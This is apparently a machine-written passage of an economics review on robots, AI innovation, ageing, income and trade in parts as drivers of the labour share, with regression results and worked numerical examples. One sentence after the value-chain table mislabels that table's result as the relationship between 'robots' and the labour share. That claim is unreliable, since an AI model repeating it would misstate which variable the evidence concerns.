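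Oleš, Prettner and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and the Wedge between Wages and Productivity*, found the opposite sign. They studied up to 14 sectors in 23 European countries from 1995 to 2020. Their outcome is value added per worker divided by the real wage, which equals the inverse of the labour share if value added and wages are deflated by the same price index.

Doubling the number of robots per worker is associated with a gap that is about 0.4% to 0.5% wider across all sectors and 0.5% to 0.6% wider in manufacturing. With a labour share of 60%, that is equivalent to a fall of 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. This is far more plausible than the 25 points per doubling that Fu and colleagues estimated for developing countries, and only slightly above the estimate of 0.1 to 0.3 points for Germany based on the cost of robots. Controlling for outsourcing and capital per worker barely changes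 the result.

However, Oleš and colleagues' treatment of sectors without robots probably affects the estimate. The lowest logged robot stock in their foreign data is −6.91, the logarithm of 0.001, so they seem to count a sector with no robots as having a thousandth of one. If they did the same in the European data, a sector's first robot would count as ten doublings, and the estimate would imply that it lowers the sector's labour share from 60% to about 57%. A single robot can't do that, so part of the estimate may again reflect differences between sectors that use robots and sectors that don't.

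To test for causation, they predicted robot use in Europe from robot use in the same sectors in the United States, South Korea and New Zealand. Seven of the eight estimates have the expected sign, but only three are significant at the 5% level, and the eighth, for manufacturing with all controls and weights, has the opposite sign. These regressions also omit year effects, because the foreign data hardly predict European robot use once year effects are included. Anything else that changed steadily in Europe over those 25 years, such as the market power of large firms, could therefore influence the results.

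### Regions and artificial intelligence

Researchers can also compare regions that share the same national laws. Most regional studies of robots look at jobs and pay. According to Ghodsi and colleagues, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered American wages by 0.25% to 0.5%. Autor and Salomons cite German research by Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues in which robots moved workers between jobs without changing overall employment or wages. The labour share also depends on output, so these results are not enough to determine how it changed.

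Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025) found in *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions* that innovation in artificial intelligence lowered the labour share by up to 0.31 percentage points between 2000 and 2017, as Oleš and colleagues report. That is less than 0.2 points per decade, whereas Karabarbounis found a fall of about 1.1 points per decade since 1995 in 57 countries.

Even if the estimate is right, it provides little evidence about AI today. The period ends years before chatbots and AI agents came into wide use. The study also concerns innovation, and a region can adopt AI systems invented elsewhere. A comparison between regions would miss any effect that inventions have equally everywhere.

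### From industries to the national share

A national labour share can fall because shares fall within industries or because output moves to industries where the share is lower. Suppose manufacturing produces 40% of output with a labour share of 70%, and services produce 60% with a share of 60%. The national share is 64%. If manufacturing then falls to 30% of output and its labour share falls to 64%, while the share in services stays at 60%, the national share falls to 61.2%.

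Economists split the 2.8-point fall in the aggregate labour share by holding one change constant at a time. Manufacturing's labour share fell by 6 points, which contributes 2.1 points at the sector's average weight of 35%. The remaining 0.7 points come from the shift of output to services.

Dao and colleagues split changes in national labour shares into changes within industries and movement between industries, using 10 broad industries in 27 advanced and 13 emerging economies. More than 90% of the change came from within industries, with China as the main exception. In a finer breakdown, covering 31 industries in 22 OECD countries, movement between industries often raised the labour share.

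Autor and Salomons attribute less of the fall to changes within industries: 60% in the 1980s, 72% in the 1990s and 51% from 2000 to 2007. Real estate again accounts for the difference. When they left it out, changes within industries explained at least 90% of the total in every period.

These results are evidence against the idea that labour shares fell mainly because rich countries moved from factories to services, and they justify looking for causes within industries. They do not show that automation is the cause, because weaker unions, higher markups and moving labour-intensive work abroad can also lower the labour share within an industry.

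The labour share of a broad industry can fall even if nothing changes inside its firms. Suppose textiles, with a labour share of 70%, and chemicals, with 40%, each make up half of manufacturing. If chemicals grow to 70% of manufacturing, its labour share falls from 55% to 49%, although the labour share within textiles and within chemicals stays the same. The same can happen within a narrow industry if firms that use a lot of capital take customers from the rest, and Autor and Salomons note that they cannot distinguish this from automation in every firm with their data.

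The technology that an industry regression measures also should not be credited with the whole within-industry fall. A decline in union strength that lowered the share equally in all industries would be part of the 90%, but country and year effects would remove it from the regression. In the estimates that allow for a separate effect in the 1970s, productivity growth accounts for a little over two-fifths of the fall within industries between 1980 and 2007.

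## What controls for GDP per capita, population and trade do to the results

Country and year effects do not remove causes, such as income or offshoring, that grew faster in the countries that were also buying robots, so researchers add control variables. A control improves the estimate if it affects the labour share and moves with robots for reasons other than the robots themselves. If robots change the control, including it makes the estimate worse, because the control's coefficient picks up part of the robots' effect. GDP per capita, population and trade all fit both descriptions to some degree.

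### GDP per capita is part of the labour share

The labour share is the real wage divided by output per hour. Expressing hours and output per person in the country and taking logarithms gives

log labour share = log real wage + log employment rate − log GDP per person

The real wage here is the product wage, and the employment rate stands for hours worked per person. The equation holds in every country and year, so a regression of the log labour share on all three terms would fit perfectly, with coefficients of 1, 1 and −1. Any measure of robots added to it would get a coefficient of zero, even if robots had caused every change in the share. Controlling for GDP per person alone causes a milder version of the same problem.

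Suppose new robots raise a country's GDP per person by 2% and its pay per person by 1%. The labour share falls by about 1%, for example from 60% to 59.4%. If a regression controls for the logarithm of GDP per person and its coefficient is −0.3, the regression attributes a fall of 0.6% (0.3 × 2%) to higher GDP per person and only the remaining 0.4% to robots. But robots also caused the growth in GDP per person, so their full effect is still 1%.

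The table shows how much of the same 1% fall the regression would credit to robots for other values of the coefficient.

| Coefficient on log GDP per person | Change in the share credited to GDP per person | Change credited to robots |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | +0.6% | −1.6% |
| 0 | 0 | −1.0% |
| −0.3 | −0.6% | −0.4% |
| −0.5 | −1.0% | 0 |
| −0.7 | −1.4% | +0.4% |

In the last row, the regression suggests that robots raised the labour share, although they lowered it.

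Yearly data tend to produce a negative coefficient on GDP per person for reasons unrelated to robots. If a recession cuts GDP per person by 3% and pay per person by 1%, the labour share rises by about 2%, which implies a coefficient of about −0.7. Errors in GDP have a similar effect. GDP is the denominator of the share, so if statisticians overstate it by 1%, the measured share is 1% too low, which pulls the coefficient towards −1. The regression then uses this coefficient, which comes largely from recessions and errors, to adjust for the growth that robots produced.

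*What Determines the Share of Labour in National Income?* (2012) relates the labour share to trade and technological change in 89 countries from 1970 to 2009, using country fixed effects. Its results are similar with yearly data and with three- and five-year averages, which reduce the influence of recessions.

### The case for controlling for income

Rich countries have more robots than poor ones, and their labour shares also differ for other reasons, such as larger public services and fewer self-employed people. Country effects remove permanent differences of this kind, but not the changes that occur when a country becomes much richer during a panel, as many do.

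Suppose a country grows by 40% in ten years after it opens to foreign investment. People leave farms and market stalls for jobs in companies, which raises the labour share by 4 points if the measure leaves out self-employed income. Companies also buy robots, which lower the share by 1 point. A regression without a control for GDP per capita would wrongly attribute the net rise of 3 points to robots.

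This problem is worst in panels that mix rich and poor countries and use a labour share that leaves out self-employment income. It is smaller in a panel of high-income countries that uses a share adjusted for that income, since Feenstra and colleagues found that the adjusted share is unrelated to GDP per capita across countries.

### Using income in the starting year

GDP per capita in the starting year is a reasonable compromise. Robots that a country buys after 1993 cannot change its GDP in 1993, so this control does not absorb their effect on output. Researchers can add the starting value directly to a long difference, but in a yearly panel they have to multiply it by a time trend or by the year effects, as with any variable that is fixed over time. Either way, initially rich and poor countries can then have different trends in their labour shares.

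Acemoglu and Restrepo follow this approach in their study of why ageing countries adopt more robots. Their preferred regression controls for GDP per capita, population and schooling in 1993, and for the initial age structure. They warn that later changes in schooling and women's employment may be "bad controls", because ageing affects both. The table shows how the coefficient of ageing on the yearly increase in robots per thousand workers changes as they add controls.

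| Controls | Coefficient on ageing | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| World regions | 0.778 | 0.231 |
| Adding GDP per capita, population, schooling and age structure at the start | 0.726 | 0.221 |
| Adding initial robot density and manufacturing output | 0.589 | 0.229 |
| Adding later changes in schooling and women's employment | 0.528 | 0.179 |

All four regressions use the same 60 countries, so the coefficient changes only because of the controls. Controlling for initial income, population, schooling and age structure reduces it by 7%. Adding initial robot density and manufacturing output reduces it by another 19%, but Acemoglu and Restrepo suspect that these variables already reflect ageing that began in the 1980s.

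Starting income can have the same defect. Japan and Germany had many robots before 1993, so their GDP in that year already included some of the robots' contribution. Starting income also does not account for unexpected later events, such as the discovery of a gas field halfway through the panel.

Dao and colleagues added GDP per capita in the starting year to their regression for the labour share from 1991 to 2014. The coefficient on GDP per capita was two-thirds of its standard error. Countries that started richer therefore had no clearly different trend in the labour share, once the regression controlled for cheaper capital goods, routine jobs and trade.

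### Population and robot density

Controlling for population turns the number of robots into robots per person. With R as the robot stock and N as the population,

b × log R + c × log N = b × log(R/N) + (b + c) × log N

A regression on the robot stock and population gives exactly the same robot coefficient, b, as a regression on robots per person and population.

Leaving population out often changes the results little, because robot stocks grow much faster than populations. If a country's robot stock triples over 13 years while its population grows by 10%, the log of the stock rises by 1.10 and the log of robots per person by 1.00. Population matters more if its growth affects how many robots firms buy or affects the labour share in other ways.

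Abeliansky and Prettner argue that slow population growth encourages automation. In their model, output depends on ordinary capital, such as buildings and assembly lines, and on labour, which either people or robots can supply. Investors shift investment between ordinary capital and robots until both earn the same return. This fixes the ratio of ordinary capital to the combined labour of people and robots, so robots supply more of the labour when workers are scarce.

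Suppose the ordinary capital in an economy requires 120 units of labour, which 100 workers and 20 robots supply. With only 95 workers, the economy would need 25 robots, so a 5% smaller workforce would raise the number of robots per worker by about 32%.

The model also implies that the labour share falls. Workers' share of income is their part of the combined labour multiplied by the share of income that goes to combined labour. If combined labour receives two-thirds of income, workers receive 55.6% in the example with 100 workers and 52.8% in the example with 95. Slow population growth therefore lowers the labour share in this model, but only because it leads to more robots.

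Abeliansky and Prettner used a panel of 60 countries from 1993 to 2013, averaged over three-year periods, to relate growth in robots per person to population growth in the previous period, with country and period effects. Population growth 1% higher (not one percentage point) is associated with about 2% lower growth in robots per person. The 2% is approximate because they transformed both growth rates to handle zeros and negative values.

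Adding GDP per capita moves the coefficient on population growth from −2.03 to −1.44 in the same 300 observations. Income therefore accounts for more than a quarter of the original relationship. GDP per capita has a coefficient of 2.2, significant at the 1% level, so robot density grew faster after countries became richer. This supports controlling for income in a study of the labour share, although countries that expect to automate may also grow faster before automating.

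### Ageing and robot adoption

Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute robot adoption to a shortage of workers aged 55 or younger rather than to slow population growth. When they control for ageing, the change in total population is no longer related to robot adoption. Growth in the number of people aged 21 to 55 is associated with fewer robots, and growth in the number of older people is associated with more, by a similar amount.

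The two studies may have found different results partly because Abeliansky and Prettner compare periods within the same country, while Acemoglu and Restrepo mainly compare countries over the whole period from 1993 to 2014. Population growth still mattered when Abeliansky and Prettner controlled for the dependency ratio. But this ratio counts children as well as pensioners, so it is a poor measure of the shortage that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe.

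The link between ageing and robots is fairly robust. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that ageing accounts for half of the gap in robot adoption between Germany and the United States. Ageing between 1950 and 1990 does not predict robot adoption after 1993, as one would expect if firms respond to current and future labour shortages. When they split the sample into 1993–2005 and 2005–2014 and give every country its own trend, the coefficient on ageing falls slightly, from 1.07 to 0.92, and is then significant only at the 10% level.

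Kuncz, Németh and Szabó-Bakos (2026), in *How demography shapes the macroeconomic returns to automation*, simulated ageing in South Korea, Australia, Italy, Hungary and Türkiye. In their model, ageing led to more robots and a lower labour share, but the robots often replaced other capital instead of adding to it. A regression that measured automation by the total capital stock would miss much of this change. The model assumes that robots are perfect substitutes for low-skilled workers, so its results are not independent evidence that robots lower the labour share.

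### Control or instrument, but not both

Using ageing as an instrument for robots assumes that ageing affects the labour share only through robots, while controlling for ageing allows it to have other effects. If the same regression uses ageing for both, robot use predicted from ageing adds no information to the control, so the regression cannot estimate the effect of robots. A researcher can still control for population in the starting year and use later ageing as the instrument, because these are different variables.

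Controlling for ageing can make the estimate worse. Suppose ageing explains 35% of the differences in robot adoption, and the other 65% comes from causes that also affect the labour share, such as wage disputes and foreign investment in car plants. Controlling for ageing leaves only the differences that come from these causes. If they bias the estimate by −0.2 points per robot without the control, the bias grows to −0.2/0.65, or about −0.31, with it. If ageing has no direct effect on the labour share, the regression is better without it.

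But demographic change may affect the labour share directly. Abeliansky and Prettner cite two studies from 2020 that attribute part of the fall in the labour share to demographic change. Acemoglu and Restrepo also related ageing to the labour share in 19 industries in 24 countries between 1995 and 2007. In countries where the ratio of older to middle-aged workers was expected to rise by 10 points more by 2025, the labour share fell by about 3.3 points more. The fall was larger in industries whose tasks robots can do.

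This effect is too large to come from robots alone. The same 10 points of ageing go with 1.6 extra robots per thousand industrial workers, which would cost about $77,000 a year at roughly $48,000 for each robot and the equipment around it. If each worker produces $100,000 a year, a thousand workers produce $100 million, and the robots would cost less than 0.1% of that. The 3.3-point fall in the labour share is about 40 times as large.

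Some of the difference may come from other automated machines, since Acemoglu and Restrepo found that ageing countries also import more of these. Using ageing as an instrument and attributing the whole fall to robots would greatly overstate the effect of each robot. A researcher could more safely interpret the estimate as the effect of industrial automation in general, but only after ruling out direct effects of ageing.

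Dao and colleagues found no relationship between population ageing and the labour share when they added the trend in the old-age dependency ratio to their regression. Because they also controlled for technology and trade, any effect of ageing that ran through automation would partly appear in their other estimates. A direct effect of ageing is possible, but this evidence does not establish one.

### Total trade and trade in parts

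Trade could lower the labour share in a rich country if firms move labour-intensive work abroad. If the same countries also bought many robots, a regression that omits trade would attribute that decline to robots. Older panel studies found a large role for trade. Harrison (2005), in *Has Globalization Eroded Labor's Share?*, used data for more than a hundred countries from 1960 to 2000. The labour share fell in poor countries and rose in rich ones. Rising trade relative to GDP and exchange rate crises lowered the labour share, while capital intensity, government spending and capital controls raised it.

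The result for capital intensity fits an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1. If trade made production more capital-intensive, it would have raised the labour share through that channel, and the trade coefficient in *Has Globalization Eroded Labor's Share?* would overstate how much trade lowered the share in total.

Dao and colleagues separated total trade from trade in parts and found that total trade matters little. A rise in imports equal to 10% of GDP goes with a labour share 0.1 percentage points higher, and the same rise in exports goes with a share 1.1 percentage points lower. Both estimates are less than one standard error from zero.

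By contrast, Dao and colleagues estimate that a rise in imported inputs equal to 4% of GDP, the median increase in countries' integration into global value chains, goes with a labour share 1.6 percentage points lower. Oil and metals account for part of this relationship. Excluding commodities from imported inputs halves the coefficient, and the same rise then goes with a fall of about 1 percentage point.

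Their main measure of trade in parts is participation in global value chains. It adds the foreign content of a country's exports to the part of its exports that other countries use in their own exports. If a country imports a screen for $60 and exports the finished phone for $100, 60% of that export is foreign content. Trade in finished goods may affect the labour share less because it need not change the kind of work a country does. Germany and France can sell each other cars without either giving up a type of task. But if a German carmaker moves its wiring work to Romania, Germany loses a task in which most of the income goes to workers.

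Dao and colleagues show that moving a task from a high-wage country to Romania can lower the labour share in both, although one would expect Romania's to rise. Suppose a task always needs one worker and one machine, and the machine costs $10,000 a year everywhere. The labour share in that task is 80% where the worker earns $40,000 and 33% where the worker earns $5,000. If both countries have a national share of 60%, moving the task from the high-wage country to the low-wage one lowers the share in both.

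The estimates are consistent with this account, at least for poorer countries. A one-point increase in participation in value chains is associated with a labour share 0.57 points lower in emerging economies, but only 0.09 points lower in advanced economies. Dao and colleagues attribute almost all of the decline in Turkey's labour share to the country's rapid entry into value chains. They suggest that in advanced economies, displaced factory workers moved into labour-intensive services, which raised the labour share again.

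The table shows the coefficient on value chain participation in several versions of the regression. A coefficient of −0.25 means the labour share falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of participation.

| Version | Observations | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 49 | −0.253 | 0.080 |
| Countries weighted by GDP | 49 | −0.282 | 0.120 |
| Sample ends in 2007 | 50 | −0.145 | 0.060 |
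| Five-year changes, with country and period effects | 154 | −0.174 | 0.091 |
| Labour share adjusted for self-employment | 48 | −0.617 | 0.252 |
| Advanced economies, without former communist countries | 25 | −0.084 | 0.034 |

The relationship between robots and the labour share is negative in every version, which makes it one of the more reliable results in the country panels. Its size varies by a factor of seven, depending mostly on which countries are included and how the self-employed are treated.

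The results for capital flows are harder to interpret. Lee and Jayadev found that opening a country to foreign capital lowers its labour share, which is consistent with Harrison's result for capital controls. Dao and colleagues found the same for advanced economies but the opposite for emerging ones, where foreign money may make capital cheaper and so raise wages.

### Separating offshoring from automation

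If a regression omits trade in parts, its estimated effect of robots could include a fall in the labour share that offshoring caused. If countries that doubled their robot stock also increased their value chain participation by 2 points more than other countries, the coefficient of −0.25 implies that offshoring lowered their labour share by 0.5 points. The coefficient for advanced economies implies a fall of about 0.2 points. Even this smaller figure is within the range of 0.1 to 0.3 points that the cost of robots implies for a doubling of the stock in Germany.

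Controlling for total trade, as most robot panels do, probably doesn't solve this. Abeliansky and Prettner found no relationship between growth in robot density and total exports and imports relative to GDP, and a control that is unrelated to robots cannot change the robot coefficient much. Fu and colleagues found that higher exports go with a lower labour share, but they controlled only for total exports and imports. Each further control also reduces the number of observations, and their panel already had too few.

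Controlling for trade in parts creates the opposite problem, because automation may cause offshoring. In the model of Dao and colleagues, cheaper capital leads firms in rich countries to automate the tasks that are easy to automate and offshore those that aren't. Cheaper computers also make it easier to coordinate suppliers abroad. If robots or computers lowered the labour share by 1 percentage point through automation and another 0.5 points through offshoring, a regression that held offshoring constant would show only the 1 point. A regression that left it out would include the full 1.5 points, but also the effects of offshoring that had other causes, such as China's entry into the World Trade Organization.

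Dao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effects of technology from those of trade. Readers can still use their coefficients to calculate how much a 15% fall in the price of investment lowers the labour share in countries with few routine jobs (the 25th percentile) and in countries with many (the 75th).

| Controls | Countries | Fall with few routine jobs (points) | Fall with many routine jobs (points) |
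|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Trade, value chains, financial integration and corporate tax | 49 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Value chains, financial integration, corporate tax, initial GDP per capita, ageing, migration and skills | 44 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

Controlling for trade, finance and tax shrinks both estimates by about 0.6 points. The difference is either an effect of offshoring that was wrongly attributed to technology in the first regression, or an effect of technology that ran through offshoring, and the regression does not show which. The gap between countries with few and many routine jobs stays between 1.1 and 1.3 points in all three rows. The finding that cheaper capital lowered the labour share more where more jobs were routine therefore does not depend on these controls.

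Adding initial GDP per capita, ageing, migration and skills changes the technology estimates little. The coefficient on the product of price and routine exposure rises from 0.247 to 0.282, an increase of less than half a standard error. None of the four new variables is significant. The supply of skilled workers comes closest, with a coefficient 1.6 times its standard error. The coefficient on value chain participation changes more, from −0.253 to −0.384, but the new controls may not be the reason, because the regression also loses five countries and seems to leave out total exports and imports.

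Dao and colleagues also estimated the effects separately for two groups of industries in 27 advanced economies. In industries that trade internationally, such as manufacturing, farming and transport, the labour share fell more where value chain participation rose more, but cheaper capital did not lower the share more where jobs were routine. In construction, finance, real estate and public services, cheaper capital did lower the share more where jobs were routine, but the share did not fall more where value chain participation rose more.

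This split is surprising if automation mainly affects factories, where most robots are. It suggests that offshoring explains some of the effect that robot studies attribute to machines in manufacturing, while computers mattered more in offices. However, the estimate for the second group is based on only 37 observations.
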